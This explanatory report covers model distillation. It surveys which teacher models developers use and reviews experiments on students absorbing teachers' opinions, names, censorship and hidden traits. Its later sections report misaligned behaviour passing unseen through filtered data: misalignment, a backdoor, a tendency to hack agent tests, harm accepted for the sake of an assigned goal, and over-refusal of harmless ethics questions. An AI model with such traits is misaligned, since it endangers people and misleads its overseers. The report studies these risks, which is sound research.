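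Both the student and its specialists started from the checkpoint that this training produced. If that checkpoint retained a behavior from gpt-oss-120b, the specialists had it too, and distilling from them would tend to preserve it. The term "same-origin teachers" is accurate but describes only the last step of the model's history.

The example of ten developers looks different once this first round counts. Suppose six of the ten took their first example answers from the same outside model, and that everything in those answers survived. The index would rise from 0.1 to

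0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40

or 2.5 effective teachers, although all ten developers could still truthfully describe their specialists as their own. As with teachers A and B, full survival is an upper bound.

Xiaomi's account of MiMo-V2-Flash goes one step further back than most. The millions of answers used in the model's first round of fine-tuning came from in-house specialist checkpoints. Those checkpoints must also have learned to answer questions from something, and the term "in-house" doesn't identify what that was.

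Open projects have used outside teachers from the start. In March 2023, a Stanford group made Alpaca by training a Meta model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Later that month, another group made Vicuna using about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Neither group had the money or staff to have people write that much, and an OpenAI model was the obvious source of fluent answers.

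By 2025, strong open-weight models gave developers a wider choice of teachers. Olmo 3, a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, learned much of its reasoning from example answers by two Chinese models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek had itself fine-tuned small models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on R1's written reasoning and released the results, as Hugging Face describes. These models combine Alibaba's or Meta's pretraining with DeepSeek's way of working through a problem.

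Sometimes the choice of teacher matters less than a hint written into the teacher's prompt. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, trained its Composer 2.5 model using the model itself as the teacher, with a hint added to the teacher's prompt. Whoever writes the hints therefore decides what changes in the model.

### The Reuters review of Chinese documents

The largest public search for outside teachers was a Reuters investigation of Chinese developers, published in November 2026 and available as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and concluded that training on the output of American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Companies now sell software that automates the process, and specialist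 workers prepare the material.

Reuters named three research projects:

- In a paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and put together 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them.
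- In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for groups of AI agents that program together, in order to train a smaller model to make such plans.

Each team wanted something specific from its teacher, such as worked solutions, text in other languages or plans. All three also used finished text, which is the form of teaching least harmed by a gap between teacher and student. GPT-4o was nearly two years old by the time of the Meituan paper, so the team evidently did not choose it for being new. A former Alibaba engineer explained the economics to Reuters, saying that an American model answers a difficult question once and the team can then reuse the answer indefinitely.

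An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that military researchers had also trained Chinese defence systems on output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Neither company is likely to have wanted its models used this way. The developer of a teacher model may not know which models are trained on its output, let alone choose them.

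A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and the American and Chinese sides each have an interest in their own version.

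Three hundred documents are good evidence that the practice is common, but they don't show how much it improved the models. A paper that reports 10,750 borrowed examples doesn't report how good the model would have been without them. Finding out would require training the same model twice, with and without the American answers, which a lab is unlikely to do with a flagship model. In their technical reports, DeepSeek and Xiaomi describe large programmes of reinforcement learning with their own prompts, tests and rewards, which weakens the strongest version of the American claim. Xiaomi alone used about 120,000 programming environments to train its coding agent. But borrowed answers could have given such a programme a better starting point, so both accounts may be partly right.

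According to the review, the government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, but they don't instruct companies to distil American models. In the three named projects, research teams chose the teacher model.

### What developers select for

Choosing a teacher is largely trial and error. *In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more efficient method, noting that the model with the best scores is often not the best teacher. Google's Gemma 2 models, for example, were good at mathematics, but student models learned relatively little from them.

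Their method, GRACE, predicts how well a student will learn from a teacher by looking at gradients. The gradient for an answer is a list of numbers, one for each of the student's parameters, which shows how the loss on that answer would respond to a small change in the parameter. The researchers collect a small sample of the teacher's answers, compute the student's gradient for each one, compress it and adjust it for the answer's length. They then split the sample into C parts and calculate

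GRACE = (1/C) × Σᵢ Tr( N₋ᵢ⁻¹ Sᵢ )

Sᵢ is a matrix that summarises the size and direction of the gradients in part i. N₋ᵢ summarises only the directions of the gradients in all the other parts, with a small constant added for stability, and Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. N₋ᵢ⁻¹ makes gradients in unusual directions add more to the score. If 90% of the other parts' gradients lie along one direction and 10% along a second, a gradient of length 1 adds about 1.1 to the score if it lies along the first and 10 if it lies along the second (ignoring the constant). A low score is good because it means that the teacher's answers lead to modest changes, which are similar from one answer to another.

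Panigrahi and colleagues tested GRACE on students with one to three billion parameters and 15 possible teachers. GRACE's ranking of the teachers closely matched their ranking by the students' later accuracy on mathematics problems, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86 (1 would be a perfect match). Students of GRACE's top-ranked teacher did up to 7.4% better than students of the most accurate teacher. The method needs neither an answer key nor the teacher's probabilities, so a developer could apply it to a rival's model through a paid interface.

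GRACE is a sensible way to find the best teacher for mathematics. It would not detect whether that teacher also had strong views on immigration, because a sample of solved equations contains next to nothing that could reveal them. A developer could run it on political questions instead, but it would then favour the teacher whose opinions the student could most easily absorb, whatever those opinions were. It can also rank only the candidates it is given. In this study they came from five model families, and six of the 15 were Qwen models.

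Developers give similar reasons for their own choices: skill in a domain, stable training, lower cost and recovery of lost abilities. None of the reasons in the table above concerns what a teacher tends to write about politics, religion or morality. Ma and colleagues tested their students on mathematics, instruction following and programming, so a change in the students' opinions could have gone unnoticed. The misgivings do not concern opinions either. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

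Xiaomi's safety specialist is the closest example of a teacher chosen for its values. But "safety" in such a pipeline usually means which requests a model should refuse and how, so a question about abortion law may never reach the safety teacher. To score how safe or helpful answers were, Xiaomi used "an advanced LLM judge", which compared them with detailed written criteria and reference answers. The safety teacher's values therefore depend on the judge and on whoever wrote the criteria.

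Developers may care about a teacher's values even when their documents don't mention them. They may discuss the teacher's opinions in meetings without writing this down, or expect later training to correct any opinions the student picks up. Technical reports are also partly advertisements to other engineers, who want to know about benchmark scores.

### Teachers that no document names

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes the judge as advanced but doesn't identify it, so readers can't tell whether it was Xiaomi's own model or a competitor's. Google's report on Gemma 3, in the passage that Hugging Face quotes, refers only to "a large IT teacher" (IT means instruction-tuned). For Gemma 4, Hugging Face had to infer from the similar recipe that distillation was used at all. These omissions may be harmless, but others could be deliberate. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their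 models' output to train competing systems, so a developer that ignored the restriction would have good reason to leave the teacher out of its report.

Some teachers are unknown even to the developer. DeepSeek pretrained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, and much of the text on the web now comes from chatbots. DeepSeek filters out web pages that machines have generated in bulk or from templates, to reduce the risk of model collapse, a decline in quality that can occur when models train on too much model output. Such a filter is suited to catching spam, but it will have more trouble with a good ChatGPT answer that someone tidied up and posted on a forum under their own name. A model that learns from a million such answers has a teacher that nobody at the lab picked and that even an honest and complete technical report would not list.

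## Experiments: do students take on a teacher's opinions and values

Experiments can show whether students acquire a teacher's opinions, while technical reports can't because they rarely mention those opinions. Researchers make two versions of a teacher that differ in one opinion or habit, have both answer the same questions on unrelated topics, and train a separate copy of the same student on each set of answers. If the two students then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference between the teachers is the likely cause.

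### Survey opinions and arithmetic answers

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, made such teachers from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They kept the multiple-choice questions on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta base model, on reworded versions of half the questions, mixing the two groups' answers in different proportions. They used the other half to test whether a leaning carried over to subjects outside the training.

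Their agreement score for a model is

A = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's most common answer, and n₂ is the same for the second group. Answers that match neither group don't count. A score of 1 means that the model always sides with the first group when it sides with either, and 0.5 means that it sides with both equally often.

The models came out more one-sided than their training data. With 60% Democratic answers in the data, a model fine-tuned on examples had a Democratic agreement score of 0.72 on the questions covered in training. With 80% graduate answers, the graduate score was 0.97. The exaggeration is partly due to the score counting only a model's most probable answer, so a slight tilt counts as much as a strong one. Some exaggeration remained when the researchers used the full probabilities, but it mostly disappeared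 when the models reasoned before answering.

For each pair of groups and each of five training recipes, the researchers picked two teachers with opposite leanings. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three standard collections: WinoGrande, a set of sentences with a gap to fill with one of two nouns; MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge; and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. None of the questions called for an opinion. The students learned only from the number or letter of the teacher's chosen option on WinoGrande and MMLU, but from its whole written solution on GSM8K.

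The preference gap compares the student of the teacher that favoured the first group, S⁺, with the student of its opposite, S⁻:

G = A(S⁺) − A(S⁻)

The table gives the average gaps in percentage points. "Covered" questions are those in the teachers' opinion training; the students trained on neither kind.

| Model | Gap on covered questions | Gap on uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Llama-3.1-8B) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
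| Student: Llama-3.2-3B | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Student: Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Student: OLMo-2-1B | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The average gap was positive for every student, every question collection, every pair of groups and every teacher recipe, even though the students had seen only sums, grammar puzzles and exam answers. But the gaps were small. On covered questions, the students picked up between 2% and 9% of the difference between their teachers. If a student sided with one of the two groups on each of 100 questions, a gap of 3.6 points would mean that choosing the opposite teacher changed fewer than four answers.

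Readers also can't tell from a positive gap which party either student favors. Suppose the student of a Democratic-leaning teacher scores 0.60 and the student of a Republican-leaning teacher scores 0.56. The gap is 4 points, and the Republican-leaning teacher has shifted its student slightly toward Republicans, but both students still side with Democrats more often than not.

Chance could account for part of the smallest gaps. Liu and colleagues repeated the opinion training with three random seeds, which change things like the order of the examples, and the agreement scores typically varied by 1 to 8 points. They didn't repeat the distillation with different seeds. If a student's score varied by 4 points between runs, the gap between two students would vary by about 5.7 points, and the average of 45 independent gaps by about 0.8. Each student's average in the table comes from 45 gaps, though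 they aren't fully independent because some share teachers. By this rough estimate, the Llama and OLMo results are fairly reliable, and the Qwen result is much less so.

Another worry is that the students learned a habit of choosing certain numbers rather than an opinion. The survey options were numbered, and opinion training affected how the teachers used numbers elsewhere. On WinoGrande, where "1" is right about half the time, some teachers chose it for 13% of questions and others for 95%. When the researchers reversed the order of the survey options, the opinion-trained models' apparent leanings usually reversed too. Liu and colleagues reply that the gap also appeared with MMLU's lettered options, which the teachers chose at similar rates, and with GSM8K's written solutions. This is good evidence that the transfer doesn't require numbered training answers. But the researchers ran the reversed-order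 test only on the opinion-trained models, so part of what the students acquired may still be a habit of choosing particular option numbers.

No developer would have picked these teachers for their skill. After distillation, the Qwen student's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 68.9% to 29.6%. The experiment shows that a leaning can pass from teacher to student through answers unrelated to it, but it is a poor guide to how much would pass from a teacher that a developer might use.

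### Bringing a model back to neutral

Liu and colleagues also tested whether further training removes a political leaning. They made eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, ranging from one that always sided with Republicans to one that almost always sided with Democrats. They then trained each version again on different mixtures of the two parties' answers.

Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers worked well. All eleven versions reached a score of 0.5 with a mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic, however one-sided they had been before. The same was true of eleven Qwen models and eleven OLMo models.

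Direct preference optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues' method for training a model directly on comparisons, left much more of the old leaning in place. Models trained on a balanced mixture stayed close to where they had started. The researchers needed a clear majority of Democratic answers to bring a strongly Republican model back to neutral. The KL anchor may be part of the reason, since here it was a copy of the one-sided model.

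The researchers also used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and rewards each one relative to the group's average. If a model gives the same Republican answer eight times when the Democratic answer is the one rewarded, all eight score zero. No answer is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the question. The KL penalty that serves as an anchor can't be the cause here, because the researchers had switched it off.

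When preference optimisation or GRPO was used alone after fine-tuning, no more than two of the eleven versions of each model resisted neutralising under every mixture. Combining the two methods made failure more common. With preference optimisation first and GRPO second, no mixture could neutralise four of the Llama versions, five of the Qwen versions and eight of the OLMo versions. In the opposite order, the numbers were three, seven and zero. Many developers use both kinds of training after instruction tuning, so a leaning that a model picks up early may well survive later training that looks balanced.

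The early training also affected how firmly a model kept to its answers. When the researchers added an instruction to ignore the question and give the other party's answer, models that had started neutral and become Democratic-leaning changed 39% of their Democratic answers. Models that had leaned Democratic from the first stage changed only 14%. Two models can therefore have similar agreement scores and still react differently to a user who pushes back.

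All of these models had learned their opinions directly. A distilled student with a leaning of a few points starts much nearer to neutral and should be easier to correct, if the developer knows which opinions to look for.

### Accepting harm to reach a goal

The effects in *Imprinting* were much larger. It studied a model's willingness to risk harm to people when avoiding that risk would interfere with an assigned goal. This is different from a willingness to obey harmful requests, and the two did not change together.

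The researchers trained two opposite versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios. In one, where a change carries a two per cent chance of injury, the harm-avoiding teacher learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting teacher learned to go ahead. They did the same with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, from the French company Mistral. The teachers then answered science and mathematics questions. The researchers kept only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly, and used only correct answers, so the students of opposite teachers worked through identical questions.

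The researchers tested the students on ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation must choose between its goal and people's safety. The table gives the percentage of harmful options each student avoided. The "unaltered" teacher is the original model without the scenario training.

| Teacher family | Student | Before distillation | After harm-accepting teacher | After unaltered teacher | After harm-avoiding teacher |
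|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 31 | 46 | 59 |
| Qwen | Ministral-8B | 14 | 19 | 25 | 34 |
| Qwen | Granite-4.1-8B | 24 | 28 | 45 | 52 |
| Mistral | Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 31 | 27 | 44 |
| Mistral | Ministral-8B | 14 | 10 | 11 | 16 |
| Mistral | Granite-4.1-8B | 24 | 30 | 31 | 31 |

With Qwen teachers, all three students followed the expected pattern. The two teachers differed by 31 points and their Qwen2.5-7B students by 28, so nearly the whole difference passed from teacher to student. The researchers repeated this pairing and the one with Granite, an IBM model, using two more random seeds each, and the gap stayed between 17 and 28 points. The Mistral teachers differed by 27 points but influenced their students less. The gap between students was about 14 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6 for Ministral-8B and almost nothing for Granite.

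Two of the students, Ministral and Granite, became more careful after distillation from the harm-accepting Qwen teacher, going from 14% to 19% and from 24% to 28% respectively. The unaltered teacher would have raised them further, to 25% and 45%. A developer who tested Granite only before and after distillation would see a small improvement, and would not know that the unaltered teacher, equally good at science questions, would have produced a much larger one.

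HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measure how often a model complies with harmful requests. On these tests, students of harm-accepting teachers did not consistently comply more often than students of harm-avoiding teachers. This is only weak evidence against transfer, because the teachers themselves hardly differed, which left little difference for students to acquire. HarmBench attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against the harm-accepting Qwen teacher and 5.0% against the harm-avoiding one.

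Students also picked up the trait from the Qwen teachers through on-policy distillation, in which the students write all the training text themselves. After training, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 28% of cases when its teacher accepted harm and 36% when its teacher avoided it. For Granite, the figures were 33% and 43%. A lab that checks the training text for unwanted content would find nothing the teacher wrote.

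Later training on preference comparisons about safety made the students more careful but did not eliminate the difference between them. Granite went from avoiding harm in 28% of cases to 66% if it had learned from the harm-accepting teacher, and from 45% to 73% if it had learned from the unaltered one. At least part of the difference also remained when the researchers filtered out the tokens on which the opposite teachers disagreed or had another model rewrite the answers.

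### Students that call themselves Claude

Students can even take on a teacher's name from answers that never mention it. In a July 2026 experiment, several commercial models answered 1,000 everyday requests. The experimenter removed any example that named an AI model or a lab, then trained open models on the rest. The trained models were tested on 22 questions about who they were and who had made them, with eight answers to each.

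The base model OLMo-3-32B called itself Claude in 52.8% of its answers after training on Claude Sonnet 4's text, compared with 2.8% after training on answers written by people (the control). After training on GPT-4o's answers, it claimed to be a GPT model in 70.5% of cases, compared with 45.5% in the control. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and the newer GPT-5.5 had little effect.

The likely explanation is the chatbot text that pretraining collections now contain. The OLMo-3 collection mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times. A base model can learn from such text what Claude's answers look like and the name that usually goes with them. Training on a thousand Claude-like answers then makes that name more probable. This would also explain why the students tended to name older, more widely discussed versions of their teacher.

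Style seems to account for most of the effect. When another model rewrote Claude's answers in crude "caveman" English and removed the formatting, the effect almost vanished in two of the three students tested. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, it fell from 66 percentage points to 28, so something besides obvious style must have mattered there. A follow-up experiment also suggests that style isn't the only factor. When teachers imitated one another, their students' writing moved toward the imitated model, but the students' claims about their maker still tended to follow the model that had produced the text.

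After training on Claude's text, a large Qwen3.5 model called itself Claude in 40.3% of answers, up from 4.0% in the control, but it did not adopt Claude's opinions on China. In all five of its answers about Taiwan, it still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 described Taiwan's status as contested. Across 20 sensitive questions about China, the retrained model continued to take the Chinese government's side far more often than Claude did.

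The July experiment used one random seed for each teacher-student pair, so its smaller differences may be due to chance. The jump from 2.8% to 52.8% is too large to dismiss as chance, although each figure is based on 176 answers to only 22 questions.

### Why the name proves little

People often treat a model's claim to be ChatGPT or Claude as evidence that its developer copied the other company's model. Such claims are common. According to *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models available only through an interface named a developer other than their own, most often OpenAI.

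In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used trick prompts to draw out contradictory claims about a model's identity, and treated a high rate of contradictions as a sign of heavy distillation. Base models scored much higher than their instruction-tuned versions. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model claimed to be another known model in 20.8% of attempts, compared with 0.1% for the instruction-tuned version. Lee and colleagues concluded that base models were more heavily distilled.

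The OLMo results suggest a simpler reading, that a model can pick up the name GPT in pretraining. Before any further training, OLMo-3-32B already claimed to be a GPT model in 25.6% of answers. Training on text written entirely by humans raised this to 45.5%. That text apparently taught the model to answer questions about itself more directly, and GPT was the name it most readily produced. Instruction tuning can also hide the evidence, since a developer can teach a model its official name. A low score may mean only that the developer did this well.

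How much a claim proves therefore depends on how often the model would have made it anyway. In the OLMo experiment, an answer naming GPT was only about 1.5 times as likely after training on GPT-4o's text as after training on human text. An answer naming Claude was about 19 times as likely after training on Claude's text, which would be strong evidence if one knew how often the model would name Claude without that training. Outsiders don't know this for a commercial model, because they can't retrain it without the suspected teacher and don't know how much Claude text was in its pretraining data.

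In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) test whether a model was distilled from a suspected teacher. For comparison, they train one set of models on the teacher's reasoning and another only on reference answers, then measure how well each model predicts the teacher's text. The two sets show what score to expect from a distilled model and from an independent one. In their first trial, with Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the student, the test identified every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02. This result is promising, but a trial with one teacher and one kind of student is much simpler than a dispute over a commercial product. Measuring how well a model predicts a text also normally requires its token probabilities, which a rival company may not provide.

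### Why the results differ

Qwen2.5-7B took on nearly all of the difference between two Qwen teachers' attitudes to harm, while students in the survey experiment took on less than a tenth of the difference between their teachers' opinions on covered questions. The small DeepSeek models acquired almost none of the censorship of their teacher, R1. *R1dacted* (2025) tested six of them on 10,030 prompts that R1 refuses or answers with official phrases, and they did the same on only 0.15% to 0.30% of the prompts.

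One reason is the training data. DeepSeek trained these students on about 800,000 examples, but probably very few showed R1 avoiding a political question. The researchers tested how easily such examples would teach the habit by adding 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and training a Qwen model on the mixture. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new prompts about Taiwan. A habit limited to certain subjects may not show up in a teacher's mathematics, but a small number of answers on those subjects can be enough to pass it on. Attitudes to harm or party politics may affect a model's choice of words more widely, though nobody has shown this directly.

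The amount of text that students learn from may also matter. In two of Liu and colleagues' three datasets, students learned from a single label per question, whereas the students in *Imprinting* learned from full explanations. This is a guess, because the two experiments also used different traits, teachers and student sizes.

The measures differ as well. *R1dacted* counts outright censorship, so it would miss a student that answered a question about Taiwan politely but leaned toward Beijing. Comparing students of opposite teachers can reveal a shift of a few points and show that the teacher caused it, which simple before-and-after comparisons can't do. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, models distilled from a reasoning teacher leaked personal data in 50% of attempts under one kind of attack, compared with 97% for instruction-tuned models. The distilled models also refused 32% of harmless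 questions about ethics, compared with less than 1% for the instruction-tuned models. These results might come from the teacher's habits, from learning to reason at length, or from other differences in training.

Some students also pick up more from a teacher than others do. Transfer is often stronger when the two models belong to the same family. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) found that bias carried by harmless-looking text transferred much better within a model family. But family doesn't reliably predict transfer. OLMo-2-1B acquired more of the Llama teachers' opinions on covered questions than Llama-3.2-3B did, and Qwen2.5-7B responded more strongly to the Mistral teachers than Mistral's own Ministral-8B did.

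These differences affect how concentrated influence is. In the earlier market of 100 students, teacher B had itself learned from teacher A. If B passes on 6% of what it took from A, roughly the Llama student's share of its teachers' gap on covered survey questions, there are still about 2.2 effective teachers. If it passes on 88%, as Qwen2.5-7B did with attitudes to harm, there are only 1.4. The same market can therefore be fairly varied in its politics and close to uniform in its attitude to risk. The 6% and 88% figures come from teachers that researchers deliberately trained to disagree. Two commercial models may differ much less on a given question, in which case choosing one over the other would make less difference to the student.

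## Experiments: can a developer filter out a teacher's unwanted traits

A developer who wants a teacher's mathematical skill without its opinions can try deleting the answers that show the opinions and training on the rest. In the survey experiment, a slight political leaning passed to the student through sums and exam answers, none of which a filter for political content would have caught. Other researchers have tested filtering directly, and it worked badly in most of their experiments.

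### Number lists that carry a preference

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known demonstration in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a language model that it loved owls, using its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). They asked this teacher to continue lists of numbers and threw out every reply that broke a strict format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, this student named owls far more often than before the fine-tuning.

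The researchers called this subliminal learning. The effect also appeared with other animals, with trees, and when the training data was computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers. Training on insecure code had made one teacher misaligned, meaning that it gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. Its student became misaligned too, although the researchers had kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. They searched the filtered data for the traits by hand and with language models, and found no reliable sign of them.

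The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. Another copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano picked up a preference from lists the model had generated, but Qwen2.5 did not. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o influenced each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

Later experiments covered more traits. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students acquired better letter counting, a tendency to hack in a test of AI agents, and a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. It also reports that success depended heavily on the exact set-up.

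A trait can also last through a chain of models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on filtered numbers that the owl-preferring model had generated. They used that copy as the next teacher and continued for ten generations. When asked to choose an animal, the first teacher mentioned owls every time, the first student 55.6% of the time and the tenth 21.1%. After the first step, the trait lost only about a tenth of its strength per generation. The trait might fade faster in other chains, because the researchers picked two of their three starting teachers for how much of their output passed the filter.

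When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the first teachers' direction. A developer who tested such a student only without its system prompt would have found nothing wrong.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single small training step. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical parameters, and training for the trait then shifts the teacher's parameters by a small amount d. This changes the teacher's output on any given input by roughly J d, where J is a matrix of how much each output responds to each parameter.

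The student now takes a step to bring its own output on that input closer to the teacher's. The gap between them is J d, so with a squared-error loss the step s is proportional to

Jᵀ J d

where Jᵀ translates the gap in outputs back into changes to parameters. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply the matching entries of d and s and add them up. Apart from a positive constant, the result is

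d · s = ‖J d‖²

This is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's output on that input didn't change. Since d was the direction that strengthened the trait in the teacher, a small step with a positive component along d strengthens it in the student too. The input can be a list of numbers or anything else.

In an invented example, a model has two parameters and one output, which rises by 1 when the first parameter rises by 1 and falls by 1 when the second does. Training for the trait shifts the teacher's parameters by d = (0.3, 0.1), so its output rises by 0.2. A student that starts with the same output as the teacher must also raise its output by 0.2, so its step s is proportional to (0.2, −0.2). Its second parameter moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but d · s is still positive, at 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04. A student whose output started 0.5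 higher than the teacher's must lower it by 0.3 to match, so its step is proportional to (−0.3, 0.3) and d · s is −0.06. This student moves away from the trait while it learns to copy the teacher.

The theorem covers one training step, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests longer training on a small image network. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits with ten of its outputs, while three other outputs had no task. The student had the same initial parameters as the teacher and learned only to match those three outputs on images of random noise. It still recognised 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

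At 78% of steps, the student's update pointed at least slightly in the direction that would improve digit recognition. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction. When the researchers subtracted this small component from each update, the student copied the three outputs just as well, but its digit accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing. This method requires labelled examples of the trait, so a developer could use it only against a trait they had already thought to measure.

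A trait also has to leave some trace in the outputs that the student copies. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) includes experiments on conventional networks in which teachers learned to confuse pictures of trousers and sandals, and students copied only the teachers' answers about digits. With a small, simple network, the student acquired about 41% of the fault. With two convolutional networks, which are designed more specifically for images, it acquired almost none.

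### Is it an artefact of the training method?

The theorem doesn't explain how a language model turns lists of numbers into a fondness for cats. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose an answer. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers to them, a steering vector, can push the model toward a subject or a manner of speaking. Blank and colleagues argue that a system prompt about cats works mostly like such a vector:

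v = (average activations with the cat prompt) − (average activations with a neutral prompt)

A student trained on the resulting number lists learns to shift its own activations in nearly the same direction. When the researchers cancelled v in the teacher as it wrote the lists but left the prompt in place, the students acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of the effect. Preferences for raccoons and giraffes didn't pass to students, and the vectors for those animals also had no effect when added to the original model.

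This would also explain why the effect weakens between models, because different models represent the same concept with different directions. When the researchers added OLMo's own vectors to OLMo, it became worse at predicting Qwen's lists. They concede that a single vector doesn't explain all of the transfer.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, put the effect down to a popular shortcut in fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W₀, the new matrix is

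W = W₀ + (α / r) × B A

B has r columns, A has r rows, and α scales the addition. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

Nief and colleagues found that preferences transferred best at middling ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student, trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under Qwen's usual one. On this view, the effect is fragile, and a developer could avoid it by training all the weights.

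That advice now looks unsafe. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that the earlier comparison had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at every rank. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and weakened as rank increased. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher whose prompt said it loved cats, a rank-1 student named cats as its favourite animal in 87% of answers, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But with 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly.

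Low rank is one form of regularisation, which restricts how freely training can change a model. Feng and colleagues found that such restrictions made students more likely, not less, to pick up a hidden trait. A rank-128 student trained on 10,000 lists never named cats in its answers, but when they added a penalty on large weight changes, it named cats in 78% of its answers. They suggest that a preference is a simple change that helps a little with every list, while memorising the lists takes many separate changes, so a restricted student learns the preference.

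The KL anchor is also a restriction, so it may fail to keep out a teacher's hidden traits. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues took existing collections of comparisons and kept the pairs where an owl prompt made a model favour the preferred answer more. They then trained a student on these pairs by direct preference optimisation. A stronger penalty for moving away from the anchor made the owl preference stronger. In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, a temporary penalty for departing from the starting model lowered the student's accuracy only from 55% to 49%.

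### Students from another family

Feng and colleagues also trained two students, one Qwen and one Llama, on the same million number lists, written by a Qwen model with a cat prompt. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the LoRA settings. The Llama student named cats in a few per cent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. Using a different base model therefore gave considerable but incomplete protection. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) likewise found much weaker transfer between models than within one.

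In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo looked for the property that teacher and student must share for a trait to pass between them. They used small open models, mostly with 160 million parameters, and varied the initial parameters, the order and source of the pretraining text, the model size and the architecture. A preference for an animal could pass through numbers under every condition, but the effect was usually faint. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median gain among those was 35 percentage points. With different initial parameters and a different order of text, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

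The protection was less dependable in on-policy distillation. Tang and colleagues screened the students' text for the target animal and related words, but a preference for bears still passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. In 13 of the 30, the unrelated teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base model. Filtering the text can do little here, because a teacher can give the word "bear" a slightly higher probability even where the word doesn't appear. Transfer fell sharply when the researchers left animal names out of the loss, and it almost vanished in one direction between two Pythia models of different sizes. Again, this helps only a developer who already knows which words to leave out.

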